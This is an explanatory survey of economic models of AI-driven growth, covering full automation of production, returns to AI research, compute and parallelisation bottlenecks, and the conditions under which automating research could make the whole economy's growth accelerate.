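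Hanson also tried other assumptions. If people keep some jobs, so that labour's exponent falls to 0.05 instead of zero, output doubles every 27 months. If technology improves with production experience instead of at a fixed rate, growth becomes extremely sensitive to labour's exponent. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. The model leaves out depreciation and assumes firms can produce and use new machines instantly, both of which make growth look faster. He thinks his fixed rates of technical progress and his diminishing returns make it look slower.

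In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson expects a jump in growth to come from machine workers because labour earns most of a rich economy's income. Farming, mining, energy, transport and construction are each such a small part of the economy that even a spectacular advance in one of them would raise total output only modestly.

The essay gives three reasons why machine workers would speed up growth, even if they were no more intelligent than people. Factories could make them much faster than people can raise and train children, which Hanson thinks could by itself double or quadruple growth. The machines' cost would fall as fast as the cost of computing. And a larger computer industry would lead to more use and more research, so computers would improve faster.

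Hanson compares tasks to a landscape, and the tasks that machines do best to the area under a rising sea. If many human jobs lie at about the same height, a small further rise would flood them all, so automation could be gradual for decades and then sudden. As in 1998, he extrapolates from past revolutions, and he expects output to double in a week to a month. But the speed-ups he cites, of 60 to 250 times, would cut a 15-year doubling time only to between three weeks and three months.

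### Which assumptions lead to which kind of growth

Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would greatly raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, but that the effect of automating research alone is less certain. The table combines their results with the simpler cases above.

| What machines take over | Other assumptions | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| More tasks, with people still essential | Elasticity between tasks below one | One-off gain in output |
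| All production | Fixed technology, no scarce resource | Higher constant growth rate |
| All production | Steady technical progress, no scarce resource | Growth rate rises without limit |
| All production | Steady technical progress, land earns a fixed share of income | Higher constant growth rate |
| All production | Fixed technology, land earns a fixed share of income | One-off gain, possibly very large |
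| Research only | Common estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find | Slightly higher constant growth rate |

Automating only research raises long-run growth less, because production still needs people. Using a common estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half. If population grew by 1% a year, technology growth would rise from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. Automated research could still produce a temporary burst of progress or speed up the automation of production.

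Another possibility is that machines replace workers only in making other machines, while consumer goods and services still need labour. If machine capital grew by 20% a year, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the consumer sector were one, and capital's exponent there were one third, consumption would grow by 6.7% a year. If the elasticity were below one, the supply of labour would limit consumption however many machines there were.

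### Whether people would save enough

If each unit of annual output takes three units of machine capital and 5% of the machines wear out each year, people must save 15% of output to keep the stock from shrinking. If each unit of output takes only one unit of capital, they must save 5%.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, let households choose how much to save in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human tasks. Output eventually grows by 18% a year, a figure that Latham-Proença also adopts. Machines in this economy yield half their value in output each year, and 10% of them wear out. The growth rate is

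(q − ρ − δ)/η = (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10)/2 = 18%

where ρ measures impatience and η measures how strongly people prefer to spread consumption evenly over time. To grow this fast, the economy has to invest 56% of its output. If it invested 25%, the same machines would produce growth of only 2.5% a year. If η were 4 instead of 2, growth would be 9%. The 18% figure therefore depends as much on willingness to save as on the machines.

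High returns could lead people to save more because each dollar invested earns more, or to save less because they expect to be rich anyway. Trammell and Korinek show that if technical progress keeps raising the return on machines, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop growth accelerating, unless people lose interest in extra consumption quickly enough as they become richer. A 1998 essay by Hanson, summarised in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, describes a familiar slow regime, in which human impatience limits investment, and a fast one, in which the world's wealth limits it. He estimated that historical trends would bring the fast regime in about a century and a half.

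The transition could also run short of funding, because automation can cut the wages from which workers save before machines earn enough to replace that saving. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) define "breakaway" as the point at which saving from the income of machines and AI can pay for further automation without workers' savings. They find that more automation can help an economy sustain breakaway even if it slightly lowers total output, because it moves income to the owners whose saving pays for the machines. This is consistent with current evidence that people who live mainly on capital income save a larger share of it than people who live mainly on wages.

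### Why software is not enough

An AI system that can do any office job cannot build a power station by itself, so growth driven by machines that build more machines also needs robots. The two main barriers that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) identifies are teaching robots to move as flexibly as people and making them cheaply. People would have to help build the first general-purpose robots, so growth would probably rise slowly at first. The paper also notes that capital accumulation explains little of modern income growth, because capital earns only about a quarter of all income, and that efficiency gains explain most of it. The Solow model predicts this pattern as long as machines still need workers.

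Software could still raise growth sharply for a while. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI affects only cognitive work, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and the supply of capital adjusts slowly. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is then 32% higher than it would be without AI and is growing by 15% a year, but people still do the physical work needed to build more machines. The scenarios stop at 2030 largely because they leave out advances in robotics.

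Latham-Proença estimates that growth would be 7.7% a year if machines did half of the tasks that people now do, and 12.1% if they did three quarters. These figures come from a smooth curve between 2% growth today and 18% under full automation, so they depend on the 18% figure, which is uncertain. Latham-Proença also warns that diminishing returns would persist if some tasks still needed people, so growth might not stay at these rates.

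### What a fixed supply of land changes

If machines did all the work, growth would settle at a constant rate rather than accelerate because land is in fixed supply, but that rate could be far above today's. Natural resources currently earn less than 5% of income. With a 5% share, technical progress of 1.3% a year would support steady output growth of 1.3%/0.05, or 26% a year. With a 10% share, which Korinek and Suh use in one simulation, growth would be 13%.

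Without technical progress, growth would eventually stop, at a level of output that depends heavily on land's share, even though that share matters little today. In the earlier example, with 25% saving, 5% depreciation and capital worth three years' output at the start, output would rise about 16,000-fold before growth stopped if land's share were 5%, and about 100-fold if it were 10%.

These calculations assume that land's share of income stays fixed, which requires an elasticity of substitution of one between land and machines. If the elasticity were 0.5 and land's share started at 5%, output could never exceed 20 times its starting level unless technology made better use of land. Trammell and Korinek report that estimates for energy and other natural resources are often well below one over short periods but significantly higher over longer ones. They doubt that resources will impose a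 hard limit in the foreseeable future, partly because the resource share of income is not noticeably rising. At 20% growth a year, output would take about 16 years to reach 20 times today's level, although growth would slow well before output reached such a ceiling.

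## Growth when AI carries out AI research

Machines can also produce ideas, which completes the feedback loop. This could happen fastest in AI research itself, because better AI software is also better at research and can be copied without building a factory. If AI systems did the research that improves AI systems, progress might keep speeding up even with a fixed stock of chips, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. It depends on whether each improvement adds research capacity faster than the next improvement gets harder to find.

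### From the idea production function to a feedback loop

Most models start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ a constant for their productivity. Economists call this an idea production function. The parameter λ (lambda), which is at most one, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast. The parameter β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives

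growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as technology improves. If λ and β both equal one, the number of researchers must double every time technology doubles to keep growth steady.

In models of AI research, A usually stands for software efficiency, the amount of useful work an AI system gets out of a given amount of computing power. Suppose AI systems can do research as well as people and do all of it. The number of researchers is then the computing power that runs them, C, times software efficiency:

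L = C × A

Doubling software efficiency now doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Putting this into the growth equation gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, the growth rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Modellers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research.

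The parameter r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) illustrates why r must exceed one for growth to accelerate. A system with 200 units of accumulated input that reinvests 2 units a year grows by 1%. Once it has 400 units, it must reinvest 4 a year to keep that rate. If its output has more than doubled by then, it can reinvest more than 4, and growth speeds up.

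Ord points out that these equations describe growth in the quantity of AI labour, not in its intelligence. The result is therefore something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also research how to make themselves more intelligent.

### Two cases with opposite results

Suppose λ = 1 and software efficiency is doubling every 12 months when AI takes over the research. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table compares β = 0.5 with β = 1.25.

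| Doubling of software efficiency | β = 0.5 (r = 2) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 8.5 months | 14.3 months |
| 3rd | 6 months | 17 months |
| 5th | 3 months | 24 months |
| 10th | 16 days | 57 months |
| First ten together | 40 months | 25 years |
| All doublings together | 41 months | never ends |

When r is 2, software becomes about a thousand times more efficient in 40 months, and the equation predicts infinite efficiency a month later. When r is 0.8, the same gain takes 25 years.

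The speed of progress also depends on the sizes of λ and β, not just their ratio r. If λ were 0.5 and β 0.25, r would still be 2, but each doubling would take 84% as long as the last instead of 71%, and all the doublings together would take 75 months instead of 41. Speed also depends on how long the first doubling takes. If automation cut it from 12 months to one, even the decelerating case would reach its thousandfold gain in about two years. Progress can therefore be very fast for a short period when r is below one, although it can't keep accelerating.

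### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate r, the ratio λ/β, from periods when software improved at a steady rate. For growth to stay constant in Jones's equation, λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal β times the growth rate of A. So r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is one.

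The table combines estimates that Forethought gives with others that Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects from the literature.

| Field | Estimate of r | Range, where given |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Image recognition, training efficiency | 1.4 | |
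| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Automated problem solvers | 3.5 | |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but several of the ranges include 1. The estimates also measure only efficiency, meaning getting the same performance from less computing power. Software progress also lets AI systems do new things, which raises r, while a shortage of computing power for experiments lowers it. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, allow for both and give a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

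The best-known argument that r is high enough comes from Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. They find that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which in their model means that progress would accelerate after full automation. They also expect a large initial jump, because the chips available by then could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. If an explosion followed, the first systems able to automate AI research could produce far more advanced ones within months. Forethought reports their range for r as 0.5 to 2 after allowing for limited experiments, and gives about a 50% chance that the software loop would accelerate by itself, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

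Estimates of r come from a period when laboratories were buying more chips as well as hiring more people. If the extra chips produced some of the progress that these estimates credit to researchers, r for researchers alone is lower. The size of λ is also uncertain. Li and colleagues take a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01 from earlier work, only as an illustration. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, those values give a singularity after 19 months. But a λ above one is odd, because it means that each researcher achieves more when more of them work in parallel, whereas duplicated effort would make each achieve less.

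Davidson and Houlden also estimated how much progress an explosion would bring. Their estimate depends on r, on how much research speeds up at the moment of automation, and on how far software can improve before reaching its limits. They think there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Their estimate of the limits comes largely from interviews about how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain. In an online discussion of the paper, one author called these figures especially speculative and accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than in their simulations, which leaves more room for a very large explosion.

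### Experiments need chips as well as thought

Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, which uses a lot of computing power. A million AI researchers with no more chips than before might think of far more experiments than they could run. This limit is the main objection to a software intelligence explosion, and its strength depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and the computing power used for research.

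Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for an explosion at different values of the elasticity. If the elasticity is above one, λ must exceed β, as before. If it is exactly one, λ times the weight of researchers in the research process must exceed β. If it is below one, research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are, and an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers.

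The elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour was estimated using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, by comparing how much computing power the companies used per employee as it became cheaper relative to wages. If companies switch heavily towards whichever input gets cheaper, computing power and labour are good substitutes.

| What researchers are combined with | Estimated elasticity | Interpretation |
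|---|---|---|
| Total research computing power | 2.58 | Good substitutes |
| Number of experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | Almost perfect complements |

The results conflict because the price of an experiment and the price of computing power moved in opposite directions. Computing power became much cheaper, and companies used far more of it per employee, which suggests that they can easily substitute it for labor. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of an experiment at that scale rose faster than wages. The model does not allow an elasticity below zero, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

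We can't tell from the data which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company spent on training. A constant error in that fraction would not affect the elasticity, but a change in the fraction over time would, and it could badly distort the second estimate.

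Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could run more of them. This argument depends on small experiments being informative enough. It fails if researchers must test ideas at close to full scale, because algorithms that make experiments more efficient also make the largest models more powerful, and the experiments have to keep up with those models.

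Better algorithms may depend on having more chips. Tadepalli cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI systems with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. The rest came from changes whose benefit grows with computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, research might therefore produce algorithms that nobody has the hardware to exploit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests another possible explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have ever more chips, and could look for different algorithms if chips became scarce.

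### More AI researchers or better ones

The basic equation treats many weak researchers as equivalent to a few strong ones. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which determines how much work AI does per chip on tasks it can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks it can perform.

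AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, AI can do its own tasks with very little computing power, but people become the bottleneck on the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so the supply of AI labour does not grow. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and the lower one determines whether research accelerates.

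Tadepalli estimates that each year AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07. Capability is harder to observe because there is no complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If longer tasks are harder and research work has the same spread of task lengths as METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. After removing the part of the trend that came from more computing power, Tadepalli gets capability returns of 3.45.

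| Result in 200,000 simulations | Share |
|---|---|
| Both returns above one, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability returns above one | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above one | 7% |
| Neither above one | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. The finding that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations is more informative. Estimates of efficiency progress range from about 9% a year, for improvements that work at any scale, to more than threefold a year, based on the prices of running AI models. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

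An efficiency return of 1.07 would also mean a very slow start. With β at one and a first doubling of 12 months, the doublings would take 21 years to reach infinity, compared with 41 months when r is 2. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and including it would make an explosion less likely. The model also treats an AI with better research judgement than any person as merely more efficient, and it never reaches full automation, so it may understate what very capable AI researchers could do.

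### The time that each round takes

All of these equations treat improvement as continuous, so a better AI instantly becomes a better researcher. In practice, someone has to design, train and deploy each new system. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

If every round of AI research takes at least a month, at most 12 fit in a year. Each adds a finite amount to AI capability, however large, so capability is still finite at the end of the year. A singularity needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds must shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite. Halving the length each time is enough, as in Solomonoff's argument about computing speed. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also get shorter, but their total length grows without limit.

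| What each round adds | Length of each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed percentage | Constant | Exponential growth |
| A rising percentage, without limit | Constant | Faster than exponential, no singularity |
| A fixed amount | Halves every time | Singularity |
| A fixed percentage | Shortens to a minimum | Growth speeds up, then becomes exponential |

Growth can therefore be faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity at any date. In continuous models this happens only in a narrow range of cases, such as when the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A, which produces double exponential growth. When each round of improvement takes time, such growth is the normal result of strong feedback. For example, the hyperbolic equation with p equal to two has a singularity when improvement is continuous, but produces double exponential growth when each round has a fixed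 length. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a different model, in which any fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research prevents a singularity. If r is above one, the number of doublings so far eventually multiplies by r over each period as long as the delay.

Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, not for the returns to research, λ/β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, Ord's r is 1.5, while the returns to research are 2. Both exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, but they are not otherwise comparable.

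Ord doubts that generation times can fall close to zero. Rewriting the software tools around an AI model can take seconds, but designing a better way to train one takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips takes decades. The fast kinds of improvement cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would probably run out if nothing else changed. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency.

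Ord thinks that in a plausible explosion, progress would start at the human rate, speed up as machines shortened each round, and then continue at a much faster exponential rate once the rounds could get no shorter. Finally it would level off near some limit. Such an explosion could still be dangerous, since research that was ten times faster would produce a decade of progress every year even without further acceleration.

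The argument also implies that an explosion is harder to recognise. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is faster than exponential, but would not lead to a singularity if the pattern continued. Some measures can even reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. For example, as an AI approaches perfect reliability on a set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes rises without limit, even if it still can't do many other things. Ord thinks AI companies should perhaps have to report their generation times.

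### How much AI research machines did in 2026

By late 2026 AI was doing a substantial part of AI research, though people still directed it. Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development gives the most direct estimate. According to Tadepalli, the company divided its model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of this work under human supervision in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and the company did not publish the list of tasks, so outsiders cannot repeat the exercise.

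Other measures also rose quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. By mid-August, according to Li and colleagues, OpenAI's coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. These figures show how much AI companies use their own systems, but lines of code and hours of running time don't measure research progress.

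Deciding what to do next is more central to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic comparison of decisions made by human researchers and Claude models in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Good judgement matters for the compute objection because researchers who choose experiments better need fewer chips to make the same progress. But the win rate does not show how many chips better decisions would save.

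Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their calibration, doubling cumulative research effort doubles software efficiency, which raises the index by about 4.5 points. For the acceleration to continue, that 4.5-point rise must at least double research effort, so each point must increase research effort by at least roughly 15%.

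The productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff works out at about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported a fourfold gain. A gain of 15% a point over those 16 points would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A wider METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

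The calculation is sensitive to the returns to research, which it sets at one. If the returns were instead 1.89, as estimated for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8% a point, and a true fourfold gain would just exceed it. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. Most of the increase that Anthropic measured between February and August came too late to affect the April survey.

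## From faster AI research to faster growth of the whole economy

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might have little effect on the rest of the economy, because it requires only AI that is good at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities useful for this "narrow" and the abilities that raise economic output "broad". They think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, because a computer can quickly check whether a change makes a program run faster. It takes longer to find out whether a new way of running a hospital works.

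If AI software doubles in efficiency at ever shorter intervals, but each doubling adds half as much to AI's practical abilities as the one before, the total gain will never exceed twice the first gain. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data about practical work could make the gains shrink like this. They also think a narrow AI system might discover something that removes the obstacle, such as algorithms that learn from far fewer examples.

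The effect on output also depends on how much of production AI can do. Suppose labour earns 60% of income, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, and the supply of AI labour rises a millionfold. Before any extra investment, output rises by 9% if AI does 1% of production tasks, but 63-fold if it does half of them.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's capabilities are already exploding and that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth. They still think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because several conditions would all have to hold. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy and also make technology grow explosively. People would have to keep spending heavily on the goods that machines make, instead of shifting to work that still needs people. Firms would need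 buyers for the extra output and would have to invest enough to produce it, and losses from AI-driven cyberattacks would have to stay limited.

### Two kinds of feedback

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (NBER Working Paper 35155, 2026), Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek calculate how much automation would make the whole economy's growth accelerate. They divide the economy into four sectors. Software research makes AI programs more efficient, hardware research improves chips, and general research raises productivity everywhere else. The fourth sector produces final output, which includes consumer goods and new machines. In each sector, AI does some share of the tasks and people do the rest.

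Technological feedback occurs when progress in one research sector speeds up progress in another. Better chips let the economy run more AI researchers, who write better software. Better software then gets more research out of each chip, including research into better chips. This loop can operate even if the number of machines never changes.

In the economic feedback loop, AI raises output, and people can spend part of the extra income on more machines, which do more production and research. General research contributes to this loop by making the economy richer, even if it never improves a chip or an AI program.

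Economic feedback already operates on a smaller scale inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company with better models earns more and can buy more chips, even if GDP doesn't visibly change. AI company revenues have been growing about threefold a year, although outside investors still fund most of the spending. The evidence for feedback across the whole economy is much weaker. In a 2026 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

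### The condition for accelerating growth

Let AI labour mean software efficiency times chip quality times the number of machines. The two loops then combine into a single condition, which depends on how much further AI labour a 1% rise in AI labour eventually produces if the number of people stays the same.

If AI does a share f of the tasks in some kind of research, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, then 1% more AI labour raises research effort by f%. The returns to research, r, determine how much progress that effort produces.

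| Sector | Eventual effect of 1% more AI labour |
|---|---|
| Software research | Software efficiency rises by r_S × f_S % |
| Hardware research | Chip quality rises by r_H × f_H % |
| General research | Output and the stock of machines rise by r_G × f_G / w % |
| Production | Output and the stock of machines rise by f_Y % |

In the third row, w is the labour share of income. Dividing by w accounts for reinvestment, as in the Solow model. In the fourth row, AI labour at first raises output by only w × f_Y %, and reinvestment then brings the increase to f_Y %.

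Each of these gains is a gain in AI labour, so growth accelerates if together they exceed the 1% that started them:

r_S × f_S + r_H × f_H + (r_G / w) × f_G + f_Y > 1

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues express the condition as a return on spending. Growth is explosive if each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. They call any growth faster than exponential "explosive", so an economy could meet the condition while growing by only 3% a year.

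They calibrate the condition with historical estimates of the returns to research, which gives

f_S + 5 × f_H + 0.53 × f_G + f_Y > 1

Hardware research has by far the largest weight, because chip quality has doubled about five times for each doubling of cumulative research effort. General research has the smallest weight, 0.53, which implies returns of only about 0.32 if labour earns 60% of income, as it does at the start of the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues. Automating a given share of hardware research therefore counts nearly ten times as much as automating the same share of general research, and five times as much as automating the same share of production. The column gives the ratio to production as ten, which doesn't match these weights.

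If machines did all production work and technology did not improve, the sum would be exactly one and the economy would grow at a constant rate, as in the simpler models of full automation. Any contribution from automated research would then make growth accelerate.

### How much automation it would take

The table gives the share of tasks that AI would have to perform in each case, if it did none in the other sectors.

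| Where AI does the work | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Every sector except hardware research | 40% |
| Software research only | About 100% |
| Production only | 100% |
| General research only | Not possible |

These thresholds are harder to meet than they look, because the 13% applies to every sector at once, including the production of physical goods. Anthropic estimated that its models led 26% of its own AI research and development in August 2026. Even if that share applied to all software research and the models had worked without supervision, it would add only 0.26 to the sum.

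If AI did 17% of software and hardware research and nothing else, computing would improve explosively, but the rest of the economy would be unaffected because AI would not help produce other goods or the ideas behind them. If AI also did a small share of production, output would eventually accelerate too.

Growth would rise steeply well before the threshold. At 8% automation in every sector, the sum is 0.6, so a first gain in AI labour leads to a second gain 0.6 times as large, then a third 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the first gain. At 12% automation, the total is about ten times the first gain. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks would be enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate.

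The 13% threshold depends mostly on the estimated returns to hardware research. If these were 2.5 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 20%. The returns to software research matter much less. The threshold would be 14% if they were 0.5 and 12% if they were 2.

Forethought's 2025 assessment also favored hardware over software, giving automated chip research about a 65% chance of being able to sustain accelerating AI progress by itself, compared with about 50% for software. The 65% estimate is lower than a weight of five suggests, since with that weight full automation would clear the threshold by a wide margin. Forethought gave the highest chance, about 80%, to a loop in which AI and robots build more chips.

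The condition determines whether growth accelerates but does not account for how long each round of a loop takes, so a loop with a large weight can still be slow. A round of chip research, for example, takes much longer than a round of software research. Cunningham and colleagues focus their calibration on AI research partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

### Why the simulation reaches a singularity in six years

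In Davidson and colleagues' best-known result, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other three sectors. In a simple simulation, output becomes infinite within six years. The sum in this case is

1 + (5 + 0.53 + 1) × 0.05 = 1.33

Software research alone brings the economy exactly to the threshold, and the 5% automation elsewhere takes it past. The result is very sensitive to the returns to software research. If they were below about 0.67, the same amount of automation would not make growth accelerate, but if they were 2, software alone would be explosive. Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 includes both cases, so the evidence on software does not establish whether this scenario is explosive, let alone whether it takes six years.

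The date also depends on how far past the threshold the economy is. Davidson and colleagues warn in their column that near the threshold, output might take many decades to become infinite. If software efficiency is tripling every year when the explosion starts and research effort is not duplicated, the single-sector equation reaches infinity in under four years with returns of 1.33, but takes 46 years with returns of 1.02.

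The simulation starts from recent trends in AI progress. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, and the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Once AI does all software research, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to the computing power available to the AI researchers, if the returns are one and there is no duplication. The table shows how much that growth rate would rise over six years.

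| Doubling time of computing power | Growth rate of software after six years |
|---|---|
| 7 months | About 1,250 times its starting value |
| 1 year | 64 times |
| 2 years | 8 times |
| 6 years | 2 times |

Better chips account for only part of the seven-month doubling time. If chip quality doubles every two years, the number of chips has to grow about 2.3-fold a year to supply the rest, and spending on them has to grow at a similar pace unless they get cheaper. At that pace, spending that started at 1% of world output would equal all of today's output in five and a half years. The trend can last that long only if output starts to grow very quickly or chips become much cheaper to make. Cunningham and colleagues count this among the main arguments against a sustained acceleration, because productivity may not rise fast enough to pay for ever larger investments in AI.

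The scenario is therefore a poor guide to how an economy growing by 2% or 3% a year would respond to automation. It starts in the middle of an investment boom, and if spending on chips grew only as fast as the economy, software would accelerate much more gradually. The faster output growth that is supposed to pay for more chips would also have to arrive within a few years, but most firms have not yet noticed any effect of AI on their productivity.

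### Whether unlimited researchers can work at once

The condition also assumes that a given percentage increase in research effort always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether ten researchers become twenty or ten billion become twenty billion. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of engineers trying to raise productivity at a robot factory. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, they will not double productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, test them and then build on the results. A good simulator of the production line would let them run more tests at once, but somebody has to develop it first.

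Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology, and argues that they limit how much research effort can be useful at any moment. This limit probably mattered little when researchers were scarce, but it could matter a great deal if AI made them abundant. The outcome would then depend on how quickly the limit rises.

| How fast parallelisation technology improves | Effect of automating research |
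|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | The usual explosion |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than technology in general | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Possibly faster growth, without indefinite acceleration |

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their code and records. Switching from human to AI researchers might therefore raise the ceiling on useful research a lot in one jump. But a singularity would require the amount of useful research to keep rising without limit, so a single jump would not be enough. Copies of the same model also tend to share the same blind spots, so having many of them is less valuable.

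Trammell's argument makes past growth rates a less reliable guide to whether an explosion will happen. If software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, fixed computing power still cannot sustain an explosion. If software has improved faster, an explosion is possible only if the returns to better coordination are also high enough. Hardly anyone has tried to measure these returns. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see when the extra agents start to duplicate each other's work.

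### When tasks are essential to one another

The low thresholds all assume an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, which means AI's contribution to output keeps the same weight however much AI labour there is. If the elasticity is below one, each task is essential, and AI labour loses weight as it becomes abundant because the tasks that people still do limit total output. Davidson and colleagues call this endogenous dampening, and cite a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which it makes AI-driven growth trail off.

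Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and AI does 20% of the tasks in every sector, with an initial weight of 20%. The sum in the condition is then 1.5, which is above one. If AI took on no new tasks, its weight would fall below the 13% threshold once AI labour had grown by 63%, and growth would stop accelerating.

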